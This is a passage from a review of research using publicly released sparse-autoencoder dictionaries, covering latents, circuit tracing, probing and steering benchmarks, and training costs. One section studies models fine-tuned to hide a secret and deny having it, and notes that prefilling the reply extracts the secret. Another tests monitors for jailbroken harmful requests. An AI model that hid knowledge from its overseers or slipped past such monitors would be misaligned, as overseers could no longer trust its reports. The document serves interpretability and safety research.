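Gemma Scope 2 includes copies of dictionaries trained from different seeds, so others could properly repeat the seed comparison on chat models of up to 27 billion parameters without training their own dictionaries. The comparisons by Paulo and Belrose and by Song and colleagues came out before the suite, and Brzozowski and Chung had to train their own dictionaries because they were testing a new training method. *Beyond a Bag of Features* uses the suite to study sets of latents. The copies come in only one width for each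 kind of dictionary, so they cannot show whether agreement still falls with width in models of this size.

The copies can also help someone study a single latent. Multiplying its decoder direction by the other copy's decoder matrix gives its similarity to every latent there, which takes a moment on a laptop. A best match close to 1 means the second run learned the latent too. If the best match is poor, the next step is to check whether a few of the copy's latents together can reproduce the direction, as they would if both runs had learned the same plane but represented it with different directions.

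## Discoveries made with released dictionaries

A latent that doesn't recur in a second training run can still lead a researcher to something true about the model, if the researcher tests it on the model itself. The usual test is to change the latent while the model runs and compare the effect with that of changing other latents. Studies that used downloaded dictionaries vary considerably in how thoroughly they did this.

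### Latents for known and unknown names

A chat model asked about a person who doesn't exist sometimes replies that it doesn't know and sometimes makes up an answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that influence which response it gives. They used Gemma Scope's residual-stream dictionaries for the 2B and 9B base models, at Neuronpedia's default sparsity, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

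They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and tested the model on facts about each one. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The team then passed the activation at the last token of each name through the dictionary of every layer and scored each latent:

s = share of unknown names where it is active − share of known names where it is active

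For latents that mark known names, they reversed the subtraction. To find a latent that works for every kind of name, they ranked latents by their lowest score across the four types. A latent that scores 0.9 on players, films and songs but 0.1 on cities ranks below one that scores 0.5 on all four.

The best latents were in the middle layers, from about layer 9 of 26 in the 2B model. One is active on "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on "20 Angry Men". The team also tested the latents on 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, and the unknown-name latents were active more often on these, as expected.

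The causal test was to steer the chat version of the 2B model, which Google had trained to decline some questions it can't answer. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name latent's direction raised the refusal rate to almost 100%. Adding the known-name latent's direction made refusals slightly rarer. In one case, it led the model to invent an answer about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, whom the model had declined to discuss without steering.

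These pushes were about twice as long as the activation vector, and a push that strong might disrupt the model whatever its direction. The team therefore compared them with pushes along ten random latents at the same layer and strength. They also ran a test without a push. They edited every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write in the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. Steering had similar but weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

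Ferrando and colleagues traced part of the mechanism to attention heads. In Gemma 2 2B, certain heads in layers 18 and 20 carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt and attend more to known names than unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name latent reduced this attention, even to known names.

Gemma Scope covers every layer, so the team could search the whole model for the most general latent. Llama Scope let them repeat the search on a second model family without training anything. The result also shows that latents from a base model can control a behaviour that comes mostly from chat training. Telling known names from unknown ones does not require a dictionary, though. When Vicentino repeated the search on Qwen3.6 27B in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, the best latent had an AUROC of 0.814 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). An ordinary linear probe reached 0.887, but the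 difference was not statistically clear.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for latents that predict when a chat model is about to give a wrong answer. Gemma Scope has no dictionaries for the 2B chat model, so they used one that Joseph Bloom had released for the chat version of the first Gemma 2B. Its best latent separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. On ordinary text, this latent is also active in sentences about undisclosed facts, such as the cause of a fire that is still under investigation. This makes it more plausible that the latent represents missing knowledge rather than merely correlating with errors on these questions.

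### Recovering a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested whether a dictionary can reveal what a model has learned to conceal. They fine-tuned chat models to use a piece of information but deny having it.

| Secret | Model | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| A word that the model gives hints about but never says | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope, layer 32 |
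| The user's gender | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope, layer 23 |
| A base64-encoded instruction that the model follows but won't decode | Llama 3.3 70B | Goodfire, layer 50 |

For Gemma, the team could try different layers and keep the ones that worked best, but Goodfire's single-layer release left no choice for Llama.

They ran each model on a prompt, collected the active latents at selected tokens, and ranked them by

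score = average activation × log(1 / density)

where density is the share of ordinary tokens on which the latent is active. The second factor reduces the rank of latents that are active on almost everything. For example, a latent with an average activation of 10 that is active on one token in ten scores about 23, while one with an activation of 4 that is active on one token in 10,000 scores about 37. The team gave the labels of the top latents, or the tokens closest to their directions, to a smaller language model acting as an auditor, which then guessed the secret.

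On ordinary prompts, the auditor's guesses were significantly more accurate in most settings with this information than with only the prompt and the reply. The study did not steer with latents, so its main check is a control in which the team extracted the same kind of information from the model before fine-tuning. That information did not help the auditor and was sometimes misleading, except with the base64 model, because the original Llama could already decode some base64.

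An earlier draft reported much better results, but the team had fine-tuned the two Gemma models only on text related to the secret, which biased their activations towards it on every prompt. Mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat made the results less impressive but more realistic. Any test of a dictionary on a model with a planted secret needs the same precaution.

Starting the model's reply for it, with words such as "My secret is:", was a better way to get the secrets than reading latents. It worked over 90% of the time for the gender and base64 models and requires no access to activations. Tokens were more useful to the auditor than the dictionaries' labels, which were often too broad to identify a specific secret. The releases made it easy to include dictionaries in the comparison, but the secrets could have been recovered without them.

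### Deception latents and claims of experience

Labels matter more when researchers use them to choose which latents to steer. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) steered Llama 3.3 70B through Goodfire's API, using latents with labels about deception and roleplay. They told the model to keep its attention on its own focusing, then asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?"

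In each trial, they picked two to four of these latents at random and either suppressed (values from −0.6 to −0.4) or amplified them (0.4 to 0.6). Over 50 trials per condition, the model claimed to be conscious in 96% of trials with the latents suppressed and 16% with them amplified. Steering six latents one at a time gave the same pattern.

Berg and colleagues argue that if the model were only playing a role, amplifying roleplay latents should make it claim experience more often, but it did so less often. On this reading, the model's usual denials are closer to roleplay than its claims are. The researchers do not conclude that the model is conscious.

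That argument depends on the labels being correct. This is uncertain because steering deception latents had not stopped the same model from lying in *The Secret Agenda*. Berg and colleagues tried to support the labels with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 when they suppressed the latents and 0.20 when they amplified them.

This is weaker support than it looks, because both scores come from a steered model and amplification may have damaged the model's knowledge. McGrath and colleagues saw factual errors when they steered with a single pirate latent at a strength of 0.6, and Berg and colleagues amplified several latents at once. Scores from the unsteered model and from steering random latents at the same strengths would help distinguish dishonesty from lost knowledge, but Berg and colleagues mainly compare suppression with amplification.

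Suppressing the latents may also weaken a habit of denying consciousness that the model learned in chat training. Berg and colleagues report evidence against this explanation. The same steering barely changed how the model handled violent or sexual content, and it produced no claims of experience after prompts that did not involve self-reference. They accept that they still can't rule out this explanation, or the possibility that the model is imitating human descriptions of experience without representing them as an act. More fundamentally, nobody knows the right answer to the question they asked, so the experiment cannot show which of the model's answers is honest.

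Goodfire supplied the labels and a model that the team could steer without its own GPUs. The team could also have made a steering direction without a dictionary, by subtracting the average activation on honest text from that on deceptive text. This would have been a useful check because it doesn't depend on the labels. The layer may matter as well. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* applied Goodfire's layer-50 directions at layer 33 because that gave better results, so steering at a single layer doesn't fully show a latent's effect.

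### Tracing circuits with released transcoders

Steering a latent can show that it affects the model's output, but not which earlier latents activate it. Attribution graphs address this by linking the latents that contributed to one prediction. Gemma Scope supplied the necessary transcoder for each of the 26 MLPs in Gemma 2 2B, and the open circuit-tracer library, released in 2025, uses these transcoders to build the graphs.

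*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies the library to Qwen3 models and describes how it works. The library replaces each MLP's output with the transcoder's prediction plus an error term, which is the difference between the two on that prompt. The sum equals the original output, so the model's answer does not change. The library then treats the attention patterns and normalisation factors as constants. This makes the links linear, so one backward pass gives every link into a chosen latent's score (its value before the activation function). Computing a graph takes a few seconds for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and a minute or two for a 14-billion-parameter one.

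*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the strength of a link from source s to target t as

A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w is how much each unit of it adds to the target's score. If a source has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the target. Suppose another latent adds 0.8 and the error terms subtract 0.3. The target's score is then 2.0 (ignoring biases), and the first source accounts for most of it. Large error terms are a warning that the graph has left out much of the computation.

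With released parts, a researcher can build and annotate attribution graphs without training anything. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) combines Gemma 2 2B, the Gemma Scope transcoders, circuit-tracer's default settings and five example texts per latent from Neuronpedia. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then writes a description of each latent in the graph. The vision-language study, by contrast, first required training transcoders for Gemma 3 4B on its own dataset. Others could in principle have trained transcoders for Gemma 2 2B too, but making the graphs requires a set that covers every layer.

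### When the graph mispredicts an intervention

A link also predicts how the target would change if someone changed the source, and this prediction can be wrong near the point where a latent switches on or off. In the example, suppose the target has a JumpReLU threshold of 0.9. Removing the first source lowers the target's score from 2.0 to 0.5, below the threshold, so its activation falls by 2.0 to zero instead of by the 1.5 that the graph predicts. The graph also leaves out any inactive latent that the change would switch on, because it includes only active latents.

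Li's tests on public Pythia dictionaries showed that removing one TopK latent usually changes which latents are active in the next layer. Li changed each active latent, one at a time, at 512 positions in held-out text and compared the predicted change in the next layer's latents with the actual change. When removing a TopK latent changed the active set, the latents that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84% of the total squared change.

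The activation rule makes a large difference to the error. The following errors are for layers 3 and 4 of the deduplicated Pythia 70M model, where public dictionaries of both kinds exist. An error of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than predicting no change.

| Change to one latent | Error with TopK | Error with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.794 | 0.075 |
| Halved | 0.781 | 0.027 |
| Reduced by 10% | 0.018 | 0.003 |

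ReLU and TopK latents both switch on and off. A ReLU latent's value rises gradually from zero, so little changes when it switches, but a TopK latent jumps from zero to about the value of the weakest active latent.

Li's correction, the margin graph, picks the top K latents again, which reduced the TopK error for removed latents to 0.128 on these layers. But it predicted the model's output poorly. In the test of singular and plural verbs on the ordinary Pythia 70M model, its average error across 4,893 interventions was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. The latents that switch on and off overstate how much the activation vector changes. In the model, a change in the part of the vector that the dictionary fails to reconstruct cancels the excess, but Li's test held that part fixed.

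The finding is therefore strongest as evidence against claims that one latent switches another on or off, and weaker as evidence against using a graph to find which latents matter to an answer. Li's main experiments did not include transcoders or JumpReLU dictionaries, so they do not directly measure the error in Gemma Scope circuits. A JumpReLU latent does not compete with other latents to be active, but its activation still jumps from zero when its score crosses its threshold. Users can roughly gauge the risk by counting the inactive latents whose scores are just below their thresholds on a prompt.

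The same problem affects comparisons between training runs. Li trained dictionaries with different seeds and translated the graph of one into the latents of another. The translation recovered 85% of the graph (measured by squared size) with all of the second dictionary's latents, but only 47% with the active ones. Adding back the tenth of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the difference. Two graphs can therefore look quite different even when their dictionaries contain much the same information.

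Rerunning the model with the change in place avoids the approximation. On an A100 GPU, 48 exact interventions on one of Li's small dictionaries took 2.93 milliseconds, while the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses interventions of this kind to check the circuits it identifies. The study traces the latents that models, mainly Qwen3, use to write, read and manage stored information. To test the results in another model family, the researchers repeated the tracing on the 1B and 4B chat versions of Gemma 3 with 16K transcoders from Gemma Scope 2. They chose the latents using 70% of the prompts, tested them on the rest, and compared the effect of removing them with that of removing random latents from the same layers.

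In the 1B model, the causal gap (presumably how much more harm removing the chosen latents did) was 0.27 for managing memory but only 0.06 for writing and 0.05 for reading. In the 4B model, the gaps for writing and reading rose to 0.29 and 0.33. As models grow, these circuits become detectable in the same order as in Qwen3. Gemma Scope 2 made this comparison easy because it has the same kind of transcoder for chat models of several sizes.

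### How Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also concerns what a model reports about itself, but here the experimenters know the right answer. They add the direction for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. In other trials they add nothing, so a "yes" is a false alarm.

The Gemma 3 27B chat model detected about 39% of injections at layer 37 of 62, across 500 concepts, with no false alarms. The base model reported an injection about as often without one (42.3%) as with one. Experiments on another model family, OLMo, suggested that the ability to detect injections comes from training on pairs of better and worse answers.

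The team first searched, without using a dictionary, for the part of the model responsible for detection. They replaced the output of one MLP at a time with that MLP's average output across trials without an injection. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0% to 24.2%.

They then used Gemma Scope 2's transcoders to rank latents by how strongly each one pushed the answer towards "No", and called the top 200 "gates". The first of these, latent 9,959 in layer 45, is most active when there is no injection and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger. Many gates respond to text just before or inside a negative answer, which fits the idea that "No" is the model's default.

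| Intervention on the gates | Result |
|---|---|
| Restore their no-injection values during an injection | Detection falls from 39.5% to 10.1% |
| Copy their injection values into trials without one | The model claims a detection in up to 25.1% of trials |
| Restore their no-injection values, then make the model name the concept | Correct names fall only from 57.7% to 46.2% |

The first result follows partly from the team's choice of latents that push towards "No". But in the same test, the 200 latents that push most strongly towards "Yes" had no meaningful effect. The second result is more informative, because the model reports an injection that didn't happen. The third shows that the model still has most of the information about the concept, so detecting an injection and naming the injected concept seem to rely on largely different latents.

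Something earlier in the model must turn the gates down. The team looked for latents that become more active as the injection gets stronger and whose directions reduce the gates' activity. They found hundreds of thousands of these "evidence carriers", including latents about geology for the concept "granite". Resetting all of them to their no-injection values roughly doubled the main gate's activity, while resetting control latents with little predicted effect on the gate barely changed it. Resetting only the highest-ranked carriers reduced detection modestly. The evidence for the gates is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any individual carrier.

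The team found another sign that the default "No" hides some of the ability. With a weaker injection, removing the direction that controls refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose only to 7.3%. This is relevant to the Llama 3.3 70B results because it shows that an intervention can make a chat model report something it would normally deny. The low false-alarm rate shows that most of the extra reports were correct, a check that was not available to Berg and colleagues.

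This study depended on the release more than the others did. Gemma Scope 2 has its fullest range of dictionaries for only four layers, and layer 45 is not one of them, so a suite limited to those four would have missed the main gate. The team also reports a gate numbered 74,631, so it must have used the 256K transcoders. Most academic groups could not train a set of that width for all 62 layers. The behavioural results and the importance of layer 45 could have been found without transcoders, and some of the gates might have been visible as single neurons. But finding the carriers and linking them to the gates would have been much harder without a dictionary for every layer after the injection.

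## How released dictionaries did against simpler methods

The work on recovering secrets showed that a dictionary can lead to a real discovery and still be a worse tool than a simpler method. Public weights let outsiders compare dictionaries with simpler methods on hundreds of concepts, and the dictionaries usually did poorly.

A bad score can have three causes. Sparse autoencoders may be the wrong method for the task. The release's width, sparsity or training text may be unsuitable. Or the dictionary may contain a suitable latent that the experimenter never tried because its label was wrong. Changing one thing at a time helps to tell these causes apart.

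| Suspect | Informative test |
|---|---|
| Labels | Choose latents with labelled example texts and ignore the published labels |
| Release | Repeat the test with another width, sparsity, architecture or training text |
| Method | See whether the gap survives both changes, and whether a partly random dictionary scores as well |

### Probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes built from latents on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence implies another. Their main experiments used Gemma Scope at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with the activation taken at the last token of each text. They hoped a probe built from a few meaningful latents would do better than an ordinary one when the training data were poor.

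For each task, they ranked latents by the difference in average activation between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They chose the latents using the labelled examples, so a wrong description of a latent on Neuronpedia could not affect the result. They compared this approach with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations, including plain logistic regression and a small neural network.

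Anyone who tries many SAE probes and reports the best one will sometimes beat the baseline by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by choosing the method with the best validation score for each task, as a practitioner would, and then measuring its score on unseen test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

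SAE probes also gave no meaningful average improvement in harder conditions, where the team cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, or flipped up to half of the training labels. On eight tasks where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, plain logistic regression usually generalised better than SAE probes.

One of those eight suggests a possible cause. Latent 122,774 in a 131K dictionary detects the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the team translated the test sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent does not activate on the French phrase. This may be a limitation of the release rather than the method, since Gemma Scope's training text was mostly English.

 

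Other properties of the release matter less. Width made little difference to the probes, and the team already used the highest L0 at each width because it worked best. They also compared eight SAE architectures published between October 2023 and December 2024, from plain ReLU to Matryoshka, using 16K dictionaries from SAEBench. Newer designs scored slightly higher on average, but the trend was not statistically significant. The core results also held for Llama Scope on Llama 3.1 8B, so they aren't specific to Google's suite.

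Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Their probes took each latent's maximum over all the tokens of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes beat the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But that baseline still read only the last token. A fairer competitor also reads the whole text:

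score = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), where the weights a_t are the softmax of x_t · q over all tokens

Training adjusts q, which determines how much each token counts, and v, which determines what the probe measures at each token. With this baseline included, the share fell to 8.7%. A follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes a recurring pattern of promising SAE results that disappeared once the team looked hard for a strong baseline.

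### Harmful requests in new disguises

At Google DeepMind, Smith and colleagues ran a narrower test on detecting harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts. Some were harmful requests with a jailbreak, text meant to get past the model's refusals. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The out-of-distribution test used prompts from different sources, with two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

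A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 even on prompts disguised in new ways. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

Fine-tuning the released dictionaries on real chats closed about half of their gap to the linear probe, so part of the gap came from the release itself.

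In a further test that didn't require choosing latents, the team trained a linear probe on the dictionary's full reconstruction x̂ and compared it with a probe on the original activation x. On familiar prompts, the AUROC of the probe on x̂ was lower by less than 0.003. On the new disguises, it was lower by 0.048 with the original dictionary and 0.039 with a fine-tuned one. The reconstruction therefore loses information that helps a probe generalise, and a test on familiar text would hardly reveal the loss.

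This still doesn't settle whether a better SAE could succeed. Harmful intent may depend on too many concepts for a few latents to express, in which case even an ideal dictionary would do poorly. The dictionary may also lack some relevant directions or represent them badly. Smith and colleagues guess that several of these explanations are partly right.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in a discussion of the results that even a perfect dictionary might not make sparse probes generalise much better. He argued that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. The DeepMind side replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but one this large suggests that the dictionaries had not found the right concepts. Marks's objection weakens the result as evidence of a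 fault in the dictionaries, but someone choosing a monitor for harmful requests should still start with the linear probe.

### Looking for concepts nobody has named

All of these tasks begin with a concept the experimenter can already define and label. That favours the probe, which is trained on exactly that concept. Peng et al. argue for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts instead of acting on known ones.

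The negative studies themselves provide some support for this. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated the harmless prompts from the harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences, which presumably helped the linear probe too. The final comparison therefore doesn't measure the dictionary's contribution to improving the probe's training data.

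Kantamneni and colleagues found errors in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Latent 369,585 in a dictionary with a million latents seems to respond to bad grammar, and it was active on many ungrammatical sentences that were labeled grammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the official labels in a sample of 1,000. On the sentences with wrong labels, this latent was more accurate than logistic regression.

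However, logistic regression also turned up mislabelled sentences when the team examined where its predictions differed from the dataset's labels. In a collection of human and AI writing, a latent for punctuation showed that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop, but running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text also pointed to punctuation. The dictionary was more convenient because its latents already had example texts and labels online. It can also separate several patterns in a dataset, while a probe gives only one direction.

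Marks thinks SAEs are mostly valuable for removing an unwanted influence when no labelled data isolate it. With the profession classifier that relied on gender, for example, a person could find the gender latents by inspection, without texts labelled by gender. He concedes that deleting gendered words also works well there, so the example is weaker evidence for SAEs than he had thought.

### Steering and detection on AxBench

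*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the main comparison for steering. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and each concept was Neuronpedia's label for a Gemma Scope latent. GPT-4o mini wrote examples of text with each concept. The methods compared with the sparse autoencoders learned from 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

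To test steering, the team gave the model ordinary instructions while pushing it towards a concept. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent and helpful answer that never mentions the concept scores 0. The team chose the steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and measured the score on the rest.

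| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

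Difference of means beat the SAE latents on both tasks. This method subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it. Prompting did far better than either at steering, although the comparison is a little unfair because developers train chat models to follow prompts.

The last two rows use the same dictionaries and differ only in how the team picked the latent. Picking it with examples removed most of the gap in detection, so the labels were the main cause of that gap. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's automatic labels often describe single words and miss more abstract patterns. But the detection task was fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

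Better selection did not improve steering. The gap between detection and steering was even wider for the linear probe, which was excellent at detecting concepts but worse at steering than the SAE. A direction that can be used to detect a concept does not necessarily make the model produce it.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) base their reply, *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, on this difference. They give each latent two scores, both calculated from the tokens that its direction promotes most. The input score measures how well those tokens match the text that activates the latent, and the output score measures how well they match what the model writes when steered with it. Latents with high output scores steered significantly better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept. Users who choose latents by labels written from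 activating text, like many on Neuronpedia, therefore tend to pick the wrong ones for steering.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that steering with the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best method. One likely reason is that the concept had split among several latents and the usual ranking missed some of them, since latents with directions similar to a probe's tended to steer about equally well.

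Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels. They ran posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums through Gemma Scope dictionaries for the 9B model and matched latents to the tags users had put on the posts, such as "baseball". They dropped rare tags, kept latents with high output scores, and took the 50 best matches per forum. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting.

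The headline comparison with LoRA is weaker than it sounds, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench and did not run LoRA on their own concepts. Their concepts are probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on AxBench's. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the concepts for which they had found a good latent, whereas AxBench's concepts were fixed beforehand.

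In control experiments, latents chosen by the new procedure steered better than random ones even when tested with their old Neuronpedia labels, so part of the gain came from picking better latents and not only from describing them better. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, which suggests that careful matching to real text can find useful latents by itself. Very sparse dictionaries, with an L0 of about 10, did about as well as less sparse ones, so the sparsity of the release probably does not explain the poor result in AxBench.

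### Trained dictionaries against partly random ones

The tests so far compare dictionaries with other tools. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) examined how much a dictionary's scores depend on what it has learned.

The first test used artificial data with known features, which were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. Each SAE had exactly the right width and L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common. TopK recovered 43%. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with mostly wrong directions, although real features are unlikely to be independent and randomly oriented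 as these were.

For real activations, the team trained new dictionaries, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and made three restricted versions. One kept its random decoder directions throughout training, and another kept its random encoder directions. In the third, the decoder directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

| At an L0 of about 160 | Fully trained | Decoder kept near its start | Random decoder | Random encoder |
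|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal editing (BatchTopK) | 0.72 | 0.73 | about 0.6 | 0.63 |

The editing test copies latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. On automatic interpretability, the dictionary kept near its starting values scored 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. In a probing test that used only the best latent, random and trained decoders both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

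The least random version came closest to matching full training. It required each latent to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, but this still lets a latent reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with a direction orthogonal to that start, which is a lot of learning in a space with 2,304 dimensions. The versions with a random decoder also had a trained encoder, so their latents could learn to detect real patterns. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Full training clearly improved reconstruction, and it beat the two strictly random versions at editing.

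The result therefore casts the most doubt on the scores people use to compare releases. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens, an eighth as many as Gemma Scope used for its smallest dictionaries, so the gaps may be larger or smaller for a released suite. Someone could repeat the check for Llama Scope, because its training text is public.

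### Why DeepMind released a second suite

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that DeepMind's interpretability team was giving basic SAE research a lower priority. Their own probing results alone would not have justified the change. They also cited Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, Wu and colleagues on steering, and a study in which SAEs did poorly at removing dangerous knowledge from a model. The few clear successes seemed mostly niche or contrived to them. They argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods. The team planned to work instead on comparing models with one another, on models deliberately trained to deceive, and on models that reason at length.

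Nine months later Google released Gemma Scope 2. This is consistent with the earlier decision, because the team still used the method after it stopped prioritising improvements to it. Smith and colleagues still expected dictionaries to help with exploring strange behaviour in a model when the researcher does not yet know what to probe for. Google promotes the new suite for similar work, such as auditing and debugging. A public suite also spreads the high initial cost over many users, so training it can be worthwhile even if each user gets less out of it.

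Gemma Scope 2 also includes fine-tuning on real chats, a penalty on latents that are active too often, and Matryoshka training, all fixes that the March post had tested or praised. Of these, only the chat fine-tuning had improved the harmful-intent results, and it had closed only half of the gap. AxBench and the probing studies used older dictionaries, so their exact scores do not apply to Gemma Scope 2. Rerunning them on its chat models, with latents chosen by labelled examples and by their effect on the output, would show how much these fixes help.

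## Cost and coverage compared, and why flagship models are left out

Nearly all of those comparisons used models of 9 billion parameters or fewer, because bigger models had few public dictionaries. The table lists the main releases, roughly in order of model size.

| Release and model | Layers | Sites | Widths | Tokens per dictionary | Stated compute or storage | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
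| OpenAI: GPT-2 small, 124M | All 12 | Attention, MLP, residual stream (two points) | 32K, 131K | Not stated | Not stated | MIT |
| EleutherAI: Pythia 160M | All 12 | MLP, residual stream | 32K | 8.2 billion | Not stated | MIT |
| Gemma Scope: Gemma 2 2B | All 26 | All three, plus transcoders | 16K, 65K; up to 1M at a few layers | 4 to 16 billion | Whole suite: over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, about 20 PiB | CC-BY-4.0 |
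| Llama Scope: Llama 3.1 8B | All 32 | All three, plus transcoders | 32K, 131K | Not stated | One A100 GPU is enough to train a dictionary | Apache 2.0 |
| EleutherAI: Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 32 | MLP, residual stream | 131K, 262K | About 8.5 billion | Not stated | MIT |
| Goodfire: Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 32 | Residual stream | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Llama 3.1 |
| Gemma Scope: Gemma 2 9B | All 42 | All three | 16K, 131K; up to 1M at a few layers | 4 to 16 billion | Included above | CC-BY-4.0 |
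| Gemma Scope: Gemma 2 27B | 3 of 46 | Residual stream | 131K | 8 billion | Included above | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Gemma Scope 2: Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | All | All three, plus transcoders | 16K, 262K; up to 1M at four layers | Not stated | About 110 PB; over 1 trillion parameters | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Qwen-Scope: seven models, 1.7B to 35B | All | Residual stream | 32K to 131K | Not stated | Not stated | Qwen's own |
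| Goodfire: Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 80 | Residual stream | About 65K, judging by file size | Not stated | Not stated | Llama 3.3 |
| Goodfire: DeepSeek R1, 671B | 1 of 61 | Residual stream | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Coverage shrinks as models grow, but the size at which it starts to shrink has increased. In 2024 Google covered every layer of Gemma 2 9B but only three layers of the 27B model. By the end of 2025 it had covered every layer of a 27B model at all three sites, and in May 2026 the Qwen team published dictionaries for every layer of a 35B mixture-of-experts model. The table lists only two models above that size, each with one layer covered.

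Some of the larger models also have fewer kinds of dictionary. Qwen-Scope covers only the residual stream, and Google trained cross-layer transcoders only for its 270M and 1B models. Coverage depends on purpose as well as size. Goodfire also covered just one layer of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, because it wanted one good steering dictionary per model.

The first Gemma Scope is the only release with figures for tokens, compute and storage all included, so an estimate for a bigger model has to start from those figures.

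### How cost grows with the model

Training one dictionary, and storing the activations for one position (one site in one layer), takes about

training operations = 12 · n · M · T

storage in bytes = 4 · n · T

where n is the length of the activation vector, M the width of the dictionary and T the number of tokens. The 12 comes from a dictionary's 2nM weights and the six operations that training takes per weight for each token. The 4 is the number of bytes in a 32-bit number. A full suite multiplies both amounts by the number of positions. Extra widths and sparsity levels add training but no storage, since all the dictionaries at a position can read the same activations.

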